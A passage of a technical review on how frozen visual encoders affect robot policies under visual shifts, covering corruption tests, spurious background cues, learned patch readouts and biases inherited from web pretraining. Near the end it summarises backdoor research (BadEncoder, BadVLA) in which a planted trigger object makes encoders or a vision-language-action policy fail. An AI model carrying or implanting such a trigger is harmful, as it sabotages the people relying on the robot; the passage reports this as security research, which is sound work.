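Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, tested several newer encoders with noise, blur and colour changes, though mostly without a policy. They trained a small network to recover the robot's action from the features of clean simulated video, then corrupted the images. The score is

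R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average action scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, worst corruption | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.40 | −4.66 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.46 | −2.54 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
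| Web-DINO (images) | −0.01 | −4.19 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| SigLIP 2 (images and text) | 0.05 | −1.75 | 0.17 | −0.40 |

VideoMAE is a masked autoencoder for video, and Web-DINO is an image encoder trained on web images without captions. None of the four encoders withstood the corruptions while frozen. In the worst case, V-JEPA 2's error was more than five times that of a constant guess. Fine-tuning the encoders to predict the action from two consecutive frames made the video encoders far more robust on this measure but helped the image encoders much less. When Yeom and colleagues shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the frames, the video encoders lost most of this benefit, which shows that it came from the actions themselves and not just from the extra training.

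The clean scores come from four of the 26 held-out tasks. On all 26, frozen V-JEPA 2 scored −0.006 and VideoMAE −0.186, no better than a constant guess, so the advantage of frozen video encoders depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Noise and blur also differ from a new table or a stray toy because they degrade the whole image, including the parts the robot needs.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. When Yeom and colleagues used some of these encoders as extra training targets for an existing robot policy, the policy succeeded in 65.0% to 69.0% of attempts under a range of shifts, compared with 68.7% without any such target. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) provides more direct evidence for V-JEPA encoders. According to Yeom and colleagues, it compares several kinds of encoder within one policy design and finds V-JEPA features strongest, particularly under shifts.

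*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* introduces an encoder called CAIP, which gave the best policies on a real two-handed robot despite scoring close to zero (0.019) on Yeom and colleagues' action test. CAIP starts from SigLIP 2 and continues training on about 32,000 hours of first-person video and 88 hours of robot data. A contrastive loss brings the features of an image and its instruction closer to those of the hand movement over the next two seconds.

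In ordinary conditions, policies on frozen CAIP features averaged 76% over six tasks. SigLIP 2 averaged 43%, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MVP about 42% each, VC-1 27% and R3M 17%. Image-text and image-only pretraining were therefore about equal on average, but their results differed widely on some tasks. DINOv2 beat SigLIP 2 at pouring (81% to 35%) but lost to it at dispensing soap (50% to 94%). With only 12 attempts per task, much smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

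Only three of the encoders were tested with new lighting and distractors, on three of the tasks. One is the image encoder of Qwen3.5, a small vision-language model. All the policies were trained in the standard scene.

| Frozen encoder | Standard scene | Extra bulb | Dimmed lights | Two added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 image encoder | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |

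CAIP has the highest success rate in every column, but it still lost between 35% and 47% of its success under visual distractors. The Qwen encoder had smaller relative drops than CAIP with dimmed lights (33%) and with added objects (21%), partly because it started from a lower success rate. MVP lost 89% of its success when the extra bulb cast shadows, and its success rate on the soap task fell from 94% to 8%.

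CAIP was trained with both a new objective and a large amount of new video, so its lead over SigLIP 2 doesn't show how much either contributes. The objective does seem to matter, because training the encoder to predict the hand movements directly reportedly produced no useful features.

MVP's fragility is the most consistent result across these studies. It appears in Burns and colleagues' simulated shifts, with policies trained on 10 demonstrations, and under real changes in lighting and clutter, with policies of a different design trained on 200 demonstrations for most tasks. Frozen masked autoencoders also did badly in the altered houses where DINOv2 agents did well. These results are a reason to avoid masked reconstruction when the encoder will stay frozen and the scene is likely to change. The evidence for which encoder is most robust is much weaker. DINO and MoCo v3 have the best support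 in simulated manipulation, and CAIP has the best support on a real robot, but no study has tested all three under the same shifts. The real-robot tests of lighting and distractors also left out DINOv2 and SigLIP, two of CAIP's strongest competitors in the standard scene.

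## Why can a policy follow the background even when its encoder is good?

A frozen encoder computes the same features for every policy head, but each head learns from the training data how much weight to give them. If the background predicts the right action in that data, the head can learn to rely on it, even when other features describe the object well. A robustness score alone therefore doesn't distinguish what the features contain from what the policy uses.

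### A linear example

Suppose the right action is a single number t, with mean 0 and variance 1, such as how far the gripper should move to the left. The encoder outputs two features:

x₁ = t + n₁,  x₂ = t + n₂

The first measures the object's position. The second measures the position of a tray at the back of the table, which the person recording the demonstrations happened to move along with the object. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent, each with variance 0.25. For a linear head with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the mean squared error in training is

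(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25(w₁² + w₂²)

Least squares sets both weights to 4/9, which gives an error of 1/9, or about 0.11. Now suppose somebody places the tray at random, so that x₂ keeps its variance of 1.25 but has no relation to t. The error becomes

(5/9)² + 0.25(4/9)² + 1.25(4/9)² = 49/81 ≈ 0.60

A head that uses only x₁, with a weight of 0.8, has an error of 0.20 in both situations. Both heads use the same encoder, whose output always includes x₁. But the head that relies on the tray has the lower error in training, so an engineer who compared the two on held-out demonstrations from the same sessions would choose the wrong one.

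The head uses the tray because x₁ is imprecise. If the noise in x₁ has a variance of 0.05, the weight on the tray drops from 0.44 to 0.16, and the error with a random tray drops to 0.10. If that variance is 1, the weight on the tray rises to 0.67 and the error to 1.28, which is worse than never moving. A better encoder reduces the problem, but as long as the object feature has any noise, least squares gives a useful background cue some weight.

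### A background that never changes

Demonstrations often come from a single table, which stays the same from start to finish. A background feature b then has a constant value c in training and tells the head nothing about which action to take. It can still cause trouble. If the head's output is 0.8x₁ + w₂b + d, where d is a constant that the head also learns, the training data determine only the sum w₂c + d. Every way of dividing that sum between the two terms fits equally well. On a new table, where the feature has the value c′, every action shifts by

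w₂(c′ − c)

Suppose c = 2 and the right action is now 1 + t, so the recorded movements average 1. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at w₂ = 0.4 and d = 0.2, so a table with b = 0 shifts every action by −0.8. With random starting weights, the shift also depends on the initial w₂, so two training runs with identical training errors can behave quite differently on the new table. Real encoders output hundreds of features, and the shifts they cause can add up or partly cancel.

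Subtracting each feature's average in the new scene would remove a constant offset. PIE-G does something similar inside the encoder by recomputing BatchNorm statistics. But this doesn't help with the moving tray, where the problem is a correlation, not an offset.

### When does a weaker background signal help?

Pretraining with colour changes or blur may leave the background in the features but make its signal smaller. If the encoder in the tray example multiplies x₂ by 0.1, plain least squares makes the weight on x₂ ten times larger, and the predictions stay the same.

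Weight decay changes this by adding to the loss a penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), that grows with the size of the weights. The table shows the errors, without the penalty, for three sizes of tray signal.

| Size of tray signal | Penalty λ | Error in training | Error with random tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

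Weight decay helps a lot when the background signal is small, does almost nothing when the two signals are equal, and hurts when the background signal is larger. Walls and tables fill most of an image, so the background signal could realistically be large.

Early stopping works similarly. Under ordinary gradient descent, a signal scaled by 0.1 starts to influence the output about 100 times more slowly, so a policy trained briefly mostly uses the object. Training for longer removes this protection against the background, and so does adding a layer that rescales all features to the same variance before they reach the head.

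Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the effect of such a penalty in general. They give a trained linear model an input that combines the spurious part of one example with the real part of an unrelated one, then measure the covariance between the model's output and the first example's label. In the tray example this covariance is w₂. In their setting the label depends on the real features plus some noise, and the model receives those features exactly. Regression without a penalty then learns no spurious correlation on average, while a positive penalty introduces some. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest test error on familiar data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. Tuning weight decay on held-out demonstrations can therefore make a policy less robust.

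### Bird classifiers that rely on the water

Real networks can also encode an object well and still follow the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background (water or land) matched the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network's accuracy on the harder type of bird was 93.7%. When all the training backgrounds matched the birds, accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination and 94% on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds (95.5%), but the background could still override the bird in its predictions.

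Their remedy is to keep the features and retrain only the final layer on a small set of pictures in which bird and background are unrelated. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), such retraining works mainly by lowering the final layer's weights on the spurious features. The spurious features remain in the network even after it has learned the real ones well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that the quality of the real features depends greatly on the architecture and the pretraining, and that learning good ones doesn't require strong regularisation.

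Retraining the final layer doesn't always work. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with a digit in the top half and a harder picture below, where the digit always matched the label. A new final layer could identify the lower picture well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. A shortcut that is simple enough and never fails can keep a network from learning the harder feature properly. A frozen encoder avoids this problem because the task data can't change its features. But retraining the head still requires examples that break the correlation, and demonstrations recorded at only one table don't include any.

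### Encoders that keep the picture and lose the state

In *DMC-VB* (2024), Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both what an encoder's features contain and how policies use them in control tasks. They recorded a million steps of simulated behaviour for each combination of task, demonstrator skill and type of distractor. In the hardest setting, a video of falling objects plays behind the agent, the camera moves and the agent's colour varies. Training includes the same kinds of change, and the test uses new examples of them.

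The researchers trained encoders in several ways, froze them, and trained a policy on top of each by behaviour cloning. The baseline instead learned the encoder and policy together. An inverse dynamics encoder learned to predict the action that leads from one observation to the next, a forward encoder learned to predict the next features from the current ones and the action, and an autoencoder learned to reproduce the image. An off-the-shelf DINO encoder had no training on the tasks. The researchers then trained two decoders on each frozen encoder, one to reconstruct the image and one to recover the simulator's true state, such as joint angles and velocities.

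The baseline and inverse dynamics encoders gave the worst image reconstructions, which lacked the background objects and the agent's colour, but the most accurate state estimates. The autoencoder gave the best reconstructions but less accurate state estimates. DINO's state estimates were also less accurate, and the forward encoder's were the least accurate. The returns below are for expert demonstrations.

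| Encoder | Walker, plain | Walker, distractors | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with the policy | 948 | 913 | 861 | 329 |
| Inverse dynamics | 947 | 883 | 824 | 250 |
| Autoencoder | 932 | 294 | 543 | 228 |
| DINO | 594 | 33 | 254 | 120 |
| Forward prediction | 59 | 33 | 155 | 13 |

The state decoder suggests that the autoencoder's fall from 932 to 294 on Walker is at least partly due to information missing from its features, rather than just a head misled by the background. The encoder has only 64 numbers for each observation. When a video plays, the encoder can lower the pixel loss by using many of them to represent falling objects, which leaves fewer for the legs. The features then lack information that the policy needs and that a new head could not restore, much as some encoders lose information about reward.

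DINO's results are weak evidence about frozen encoders in general. Ortiz and colleagues padded the 64 × 64 images to DINO's 224 × 224 input size, so the scene filled about 8% of the input. DINO was already far behind on Walker without distractors.

Extracting the state is itself hard when everything else in the image moves. On Cheetah, an encoder trained directly to predict the state scored 888 in plain scenes, slightly better than the baseline and almost as high as a policy that received the true state (890). With distractors, it scored only 326, no better than the baseline.

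With distractors, Cheetah policies trained on mediocre demonstrations scored 417, against 329 for those trained on expert ones, even though the experts' returns were about twice those of the mediocre demonstrators. Ortiz and colleagues suspect that the mediocre data cover a wider range of situations. Experts rarely make mistakes, so a policy that copies them has few examples of how to recover from one. If a distractor causes a small error in the policy's actions, the next observation is less like the demonstrations, and the errors can build up.

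### A readout that selects image patches

The readout determines what reaches the policy head. It is often one summary vector for the whole image, which mixes the table and the object. *Patch Policy* (2026) instead passes on the features of every patch. With frozen DINOv2 features on a real arm, this raised success from 60% to 70% at inserting a cable, from 65% to 85% at collecting pens and from 70% to 90% at hanging up a tool, with 20 attempts per task. These tests had no added distractors, but they suggest that a summary vector can blur details the task needs. In the linear example, a blurred object feature makes the head rely on the tray. However, passing on every patch also gives the head all the background features.

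Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, a paper since retitled *The Temporal Trap*, let the policy learn which patches to use. Their readout computes

z = softmax( q(F·W_K)ᵀ / √d ) · F·W_V

Each row of F holds the frozen features of one patch (for a ResNet, of one channel). The matrices W_K and W_V and the query vector q are learned with the policy, and d is the length of q. The readout scores how well each patch matches the query, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1. The weighted sum of the transformed patches, z, goes to the policy head. With 196 patches, plain averaging would give a patch on a drawer handle about 0.5% of the weight. The softmax gives it 94% if its score is 8 higher than each of the others.

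A softmax over patches is a plausible remedy when the background never changes during training. Training doesn't push a linear head to lower its weight on a constant feature. In a softmax, however, any weight on the blank table reduces the weight on patches that vary with the action, so moving that weight to the object lowers the training error.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested 14 frozen encoders, seven ResNets and seven transformers, on ten Meta-World tasks with 25 demonstrations each. In the original scenes, the learned readout raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. It helped much more when they changed the table's texture or the lighting, neither of which had varied in training, and roughly tripled the success rate for several encoders, including MAE, VC-1 and VIP. The small gain in the original scenes suggests that the readout mostly changed which features the policy relied on,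 rather than simply making it better at the tasks.

CLIP and a transformer trained on supervised classification did not benefit. The researchers attribute this to pretraining objectives that emphasise the whole image and don't train the individual patches. Encoders trained with masking gained the most, and VC-1 became the top performer. This suggests that frozen masked autoencoders have performed poorly partly because their summary vector is untrained.

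### More parameters, or better selection?

The learned readout adds about 1.8 million parameters to a policy head of 0.6 million, so the gain in robustness might come from the larger network. To check this, Tsagkas and colleagues enlarged the ordinary head to 1.6 million parameters. Policies with the enlarged head were still less robust than those with the learned readout. But the enlarged head received only the summary vector, so this control doesn't show whether the gain comes from selecting patches or just from having access to them.

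Access to local features is evidently not enough to make a policy robust. Two other readouts, spatial softmax and TokenLearner, start from the same local features as the learned query, but with VC-1 both were about 20 percentage points worse under the visual shifts. Spatial softmax reduces each feature channel to the average position of its activity in the image. TokenLearner computes its attention weights from the current image instead of comparing patches with a fixed query. *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, a later paper on the readout by the same group, reports that spatial softmax did slightly better than the other readouts in the original scenes, but worse than the plain summary vector in altered scenes for all but three encoders.

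That paper also measured where the transformers' attention went. Policies that put a larger share of their attention on the robot and the objects it handled tended to succeed more often in altered scenes (a correlation of 0.81), as did policies with more concentrated attention (a correlation of −0.87 between attention entropy and success). These figures appear to pool policies with and without the learned readout. Since the readout raises both concentration and success, some of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups.

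In the first real-robot test, a KUKA arm learned from 20 demonstrations to push a cube into a marked outline, using frozen DINO features. The policy with the summary vector and the policy with the learned readout each succeeded in four of five attempts in the original scene. The researchers then added toys and groceries, changed the lighting, or put an emergency button on top of the cube. Under these changes, the policy with the summary vector failed all eight attempts, while the policy with the learned readout succeeded in all eight. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the test compared only one trained policy of each kind.

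The second test used DINOv3, a smaller arm and 60 demonstrations without distractors. The robot had to put a small blue box into a tin, with half a point for picking it up and half for placing it.

| Readout | Original scene | Up to seven added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Learned query | 85.0% | 75.0% |

With the summary vector, adding a single object made the robot fail. Both rows used the same frozen weights from DINOv3, one of the strongest encoders available, and the policies differed only in how they read its features.

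### Can a learned readout follow a distractor too?

The query learns from the same demonstrations as the rest of the policy, so if attending to the moving tray lowers the training error, training will give the tray some weight. Tsagkas and colleagues show a mild case of this. With an iBOT encoder, the learned query still gave some attention to the robot's shadow, which moves with the arm in every demonstration but changes when somebody moves the lamp. An added object that closely resembles the target should also be a problem, because it would match the query about equally well and the output would mix the features of both.

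*Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way attention can settle in the wrong place. At the start of training, a random query attends to arbitrary locations. In a convolutional network, the features at one location depend on a wide area of the image. At the second stage of the ResNet-18 used in the paper, that area is 99 pixels across, wider than the 76-pixel input. The features at a location on the empty table can therefore contain information about the object, and attending to that location can lower the error enough to reinforce the mistake.

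Their own readout, FocusPool, adjusts its query to the robot's current state. For the first 5,000 training steps, an extra loss also directs attention towards the place where the gripper will next stop, open or close. Without this loss, average success on six simulated tasks fell from 52.7% to 46.2%, while the average of each task's best run fell only from 56.3% to 52.7%. This fits their explanation that some runs start badly and never recover. But they tested the policies without visual shifts, so the results don't show how often a misplaced query makes a policy fragile.

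Wang and colleagues also retested Tsagkas and colleagues' readout on these tasks, which demand more precision than most of Meta-World. With a frozen ResNet-18, the success rate was close to zero. Fine-tuning the encoder raised it to 36.0%, about the same as spatial softmax (35.7%). On a DINOv3 transformer, the learned query reached 29.3% and the summary vector 30.0%. These results are consistent with the robustness findings, because the readout had brought only a small gain in unchanged scenes. But they show that selecting the right patches helps little if the features there are too coarse for the task. The last stage of that ResNet-18, for example, represents the whole image as a three-by-three grid.

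A learned readout does not make all encoders equally good. Marangola and colleagues found DINOv3's summary vector insufficient for precise manipulation, so they used learned queries over its patches instead. Even with this readout, the choice of encoder made a large difference on their real robot.

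## Do encoders trained on web images bring in spurious features of their own?

Misleading cues can come from the encoder's pretraining as well as from the robot's demonstrations. If the mugs in a collection of web photographs nearly always appear in kitchens, an encoder trained on those photographs may learn to treat kitchen tiles as evidence of a mug. A robot using that encoder could then reach for the wrong object in front of a tiled wall, even though its demonstrations were recorded in a bare laboratory with no tiles.

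This explanation depends on three claims: the encoder relied on the tiles when it classified photographs, its features still respond to tiles somewhat as they do to a mug, and the policy acts on that response. Each claim can be true without the next, because the reliance might be entirely in the final classification layer, which engineers discard, and a policy head might give no weight to a tile response that remains in the features.

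For a linear policy head with weights w, adding a cue to the scene changes the action by

Δa = w · [f(o + cue) − f(o)]

where o + cue is an image of the same scene with the cue in it. The cue has survived in the features if the bracket isn't zero, and it affects the policy if w gives that difference any weight. But almost any visible object changes almost any encoder's features. Blaming pretraining therefore requires a matched encoder, with the same architecture, objective and amount of data but no chance to learn the association.

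| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The encoder relied on the cue in its original task | Predictions in that task change when only the cue changes |
| The cue survives in the features | The cue moves the features more, or in a more misleading direction, than it moves a matched encoder's features |
| A policy acts on it | The cue changes the robot's actions more than it does with a matched encoder, and the task data never contained it |

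### Texture preference in ImageNet networks

Texture is the best-known candidate for a misleading cue. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the texture 77.9% of the time. Training the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in random artistic styles raised the proportion of shape answers from 22% to 81%, so the preference came from the training data and not the architecture. The retrained network was also more accurate under most types of image distortion, though it had not been trained on any of them.

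Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute how strong the preference for texture is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the blended images spread the second texture over the background too, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A modern training recipe raised the share kept after shuffling to 62%, and people kept 76%.

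Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, but their comparison is uneven. In their own measurements, a filter nearly identical to the one in the comparison left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do fairly well with half the texture remaining.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the blended images. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any category, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. The original score ignores those answers, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would get the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

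*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports a texture preference in ordinary encoders, and a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training. However, it also uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, so some of the same objections may apply. Many of these networks clearly rely on texture, but the 77.9% figure is a poor guide to how much. Dong and colleagues also found that the score does not reliably predict the success of robot policies.

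### Habitual backgrounds and written words

Objects in photographs tend to appear in typical places, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut to identify them. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) list over-reliance on backgrounds among the known biases of image classifiers and cite a 2020 study of the problem by Xiao and colleagues.

CLIP has the same weakness to some degree. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a living room. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the category. The editing may also have altered the objects slightly, so the new backgrounds may not account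 for the whole drop.

Agarwal and colleagues then traced individual errors to parts of the image. They hid groups of similar patches from CLIP's summary vector and measured how much the match with the predicted category weakened. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the background caused only 9.1% of the errors, while 46.6% were confusions between similar categories, such as two species of ape. They also examined CounterAnimals, an earlier test in which CLIP's lower accuracy on "hard" photographs had been attributed to unusual backgrounds. The background caused 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, so most of the accuracy gap must have other causes.

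Counting errors can underestimate how much an encoder relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut often gives the right answer. In one example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. Relying on the water would cause an error only if the bird were somewhere dry. This may be why changing the background hurts performance so much even though the background causes few errors on ordinary photographs.

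Written words are another possible cue, and they appear on most packaging in a robot's camera images. *From What to How* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on pictures that tend to mislead it. CLIP was less affected by spurious visual cues than linear classifiers were, but it did significantly worse when the image contained text or the category name was ambiguous ("crane" can be a bird or a machine). Larger versions did better. Ambiguous names don't matter to a policy that receives only image features, but printed text is part of the image, so the label on a box could in principle affect the robot.

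Large models that answer questions about images, which many new robot policies build on, also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best of 15 such models frequently relied on them. Training on synthetic examples helped with patterns that were not in the training data, but somewhat reduced overall performance. These results concern whole models, so the spurious association may be in the language part instead of the image encoder.

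### Which cues survive in the features?

Salman and colleagues tested directly whether a network still relies on a spurious cue from pretraining after it is adapted to a new task. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other classification tasks whose training images contained no squares. They then added the square to test images and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Because a yellow square can slightly confuse any classifier, they used a network trained on unmodified ImageNet as a control.

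When the features were frozen and only a new final layer was trained, the square caused more errors in the planted network than in the control on a range of target tasks. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not always remove it, and most other architectures were then less affected by the square than the ResNet-18. Planting the square in more photographs made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not clearly affect how much sensitivity remained after transfer.

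They also tried to correct the bias by adding squares evenly across all classes in the new task's data. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network, but did not fully remove the effect when the features were frozen. For robotics, this suggests that adding a distractor to the demonstrations may only partly remove a frozen encoder's bias.

The formula for Δa helps explain this. Suppose the cue shifts the features by a vector v. If a linear head starts from zero and is trained by gradient descent, its final weights w are a weighted sum of the training features. If v is at right angles to all of those features, then w · v = 0 and the cue has no effect, even though it is detectable in the features. But if an encoder has learned to treat a yellow square as evidence of a dog, the square probably shifts the features toward "dog". A head that needs to recognise dogs uses that direction, so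 it can't ignore the square without losing some information about dogs. A spurious cue from pretraining is therefore most harmful when it shifts the features in a direction the task requires.

Artificial squares are rare in real photographs, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural cues. They trained one network on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people, and another on pictures without people. After they adapted the first network to new pictures of cats and dogs without people, it was still highly sensitive to the presence of a person, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. Adding a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle, which ordinary ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, skewed those networks' predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. It did not skew the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

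*BadEncoder* (2021), an early security study, obtained a similar result by altering two released encoders, an ImageNet encoder from Google and OpenAI's CLIP. Classifiers built on the altered encoders responded to a hidden cue, while their ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that large encoders can carry a cue into a new task, but not how often they acquire one by accident.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied accidental cues that people can't normally see, such as traces of JPEG compression. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of images that received their category's setting rather than a random one. As that share rose, a linear classifier could read the compression setting more accurately from the frozen features of a ResNet-50. When every image got a random setting, the classifier did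 little better than chance. As the share rose, the features also contained more information about the camera's make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated.

The traces also interfered with recognition. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images, and controlled which training images shared its compression setting. The result depended more on compression when the encoder had been trained with a stronger link. Since the encoders differed only in that link, this is strong evidence that the traces survive.

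In unmodified ImageNet, the link between an image's category and its compression is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). But in captioned web images, what a photograph shows is also linked to camera settings. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million such images, with weaker, ordinary and stronger links, and trained an encoder on each with CLIP's objective. Camera traces disturbed recognition most in the encoder trained on the set with the strongest links.

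A robot could face this problem when somebody replaces its camera or compresses its video differently, even if the scene looks the same to a person. Blur, greyscale and colour changes during pretraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. DINOv2 was trained with all three, and Stojnić and colleagues cite earlier work that ranks it among the least sensitive of the large encoders. This is consistent with its good results in the repainted houses, but those houses differed in visible surfaces, not in camera traces.

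### A robot that acted on stereotypes

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that a policy acts on associations imported with its encoder. It audits a published imitation-learning system that combines a frozen CLIP with a network trained on tabletop tasks. In simulation, the researchers placed two blocks in front of the robot arm, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. They commanded the robot to pack, for example, "the doctor block" or "the criminal block" into a box. A photograph of a face does not show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the robot had no legitimate reason to prefer one block.

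Over 1.3 million trials with 62 commands, the robot packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. Hundt and colleagues divided the faces into eight groups by race and gender, and found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of groups. With so many trials, even a gap of about one percentage point is significant, so the size of the gaps is more informative than their number. The largest gap was more than 11 points.

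These averages alone don't show that CLIP is the source. The photographs may differ in contrast or brightness, which could affect other parts of the system. Hundt and colleagues also compare the robot with one that never moves, and so never carries out an improper command, but this comparison can't show how much is due to CLIP and how much to the rest of the system.

Changes between commands are better evidence. After adjusting for how often it packed white men's faces under each command, the robot chose Black men's faces about 10% more often for "criminal block" than for "person block". It chose Latino men's faces about 10% more often for "janitor block". The photographs are equally bright under both commands, so brightness can't easily explain the change. CLIP, which trained on captioned images from the web, is a more likely source of a link between faces and crime than the robot's demonstrations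 with household objects, which are unlikely to have taught it one.

The audit therefore provides strong evidence that associations from pretraining can affect a robot's actions. But this association depends on CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder, because the robot matches a word in the command with a face. A policy that receives only image features has no word to match, so the audit provides little evidence about whether a new tablecloth would change that policy's actions.

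### Why poor robustness doesn't prove an imported bias

Frozen encoders sometimes do worse than training from scratch when a scene changes. MAE did slightly worse in the repainted houses. Added household objects have also drawn MVP's attention and made a real robot fail. These findings look like bias carried over from web images, but they have several possible explanations.

The encoders may respond strongly to groceries because such objects were common in their training images, or because an object like a sugar box is large, colourful and new to the scene. Showing that familiarity is the cause would require comparing the box with a meaningless object of the same size, colours and contrast. If attention moved just as much to the meaningless object, training on web photographs would not explain the response.

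Frozen features can also lack detail, which lowers success even when nothing in the scene changes. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) compared four frozen encoders with a ResNet-18 trained end to end on four standard manipulation tasks. The frozen encoders fell behind by 42% on average, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, freezing DINOv2 lowered average success on a set of simulated tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. An encoder of the same type, trained from scratch with the policy, reached 78.1%. Neither comparison involved distractors, so a misleading response to them can't explain these gaps.

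Most image encoders also process one frame at a time. Tsagkas and colleagues found that frames of a gripper moving down to a cube have nearly the same features as frames of it moving back up, although the right actions are opposite. Telling the policy how many steps had passed raised success at picking objects from a bin by 16.4%. Without this information, a policy may rely on anything else that distinguishes the two situations, including the background, and the encoder would then appear to have introduced the background cue.

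Failures may also come from how the policy reads out the encoder's features. With frozen DINOv3 features, replacing the summary vector with a learned readout prevented most of the failures caused by added objects. The new readout should not have helped so much if those failures came from a bias fixed in the patch features. The mismatch between photographs and simulated images could also explain some failures.

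An encoder that makes policies more robust on average, as DINOv2 often does, may still have learned some misleading associations, because the benefit from its other features can outweigh their harm.

### Planting a cue on purpose

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two encoders with the same objective on two versions of the same photographs. In one version, a green sticker appears on most of the mugs and on nothing else. In the other, the same number of stickers appear on random objects. Both encoders learn what a sticker looks like, but only the first can learn to associate it with mugs. The researchers would then freeze both encoders and train identical policies to pick up a mug next to a bowl, with no sticker in any demonstration. At test, they would put a sticker on the bowl.

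If the association carries over to the policy, the robot with the planted encoder should reach for the bowl with the sticker more often than the other robot does. Lost detail or a poor readout might make both robots miss the mug, but neither problem would make the first robot more likely than the other to choose that bowl.

Suppose the sticker lowers success from 80% to 50% with the planted encoder, and from 78% to 70% with the control. The drops are 30 and 8 points, so the planted association accounts for 22 points. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 130 attempts in each of the four conditions. The researchers would also need several pretraining runs of each kind, because two encoders can differ by chance.

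No published study appears to have shown a policy inheriting from its encoder a spurious response to an ordinary cue of the kind that photographs might contain. The nearest equivalents come from security research, where an attacker plants the cue deliberately. *BadVLA* (2025) describes such an attack on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The researchers first trained the vision part to give images with a chosen object, such as a red mug, very different features from images without it. They then froze the vision part and trained the rest on clean demonstrations. In simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts without the object and in 0% to 5% with it. The unmodified model still succeeded in 93% to 98% of attempts with the object in view, so the object's presence alone doesn't explain the failures.

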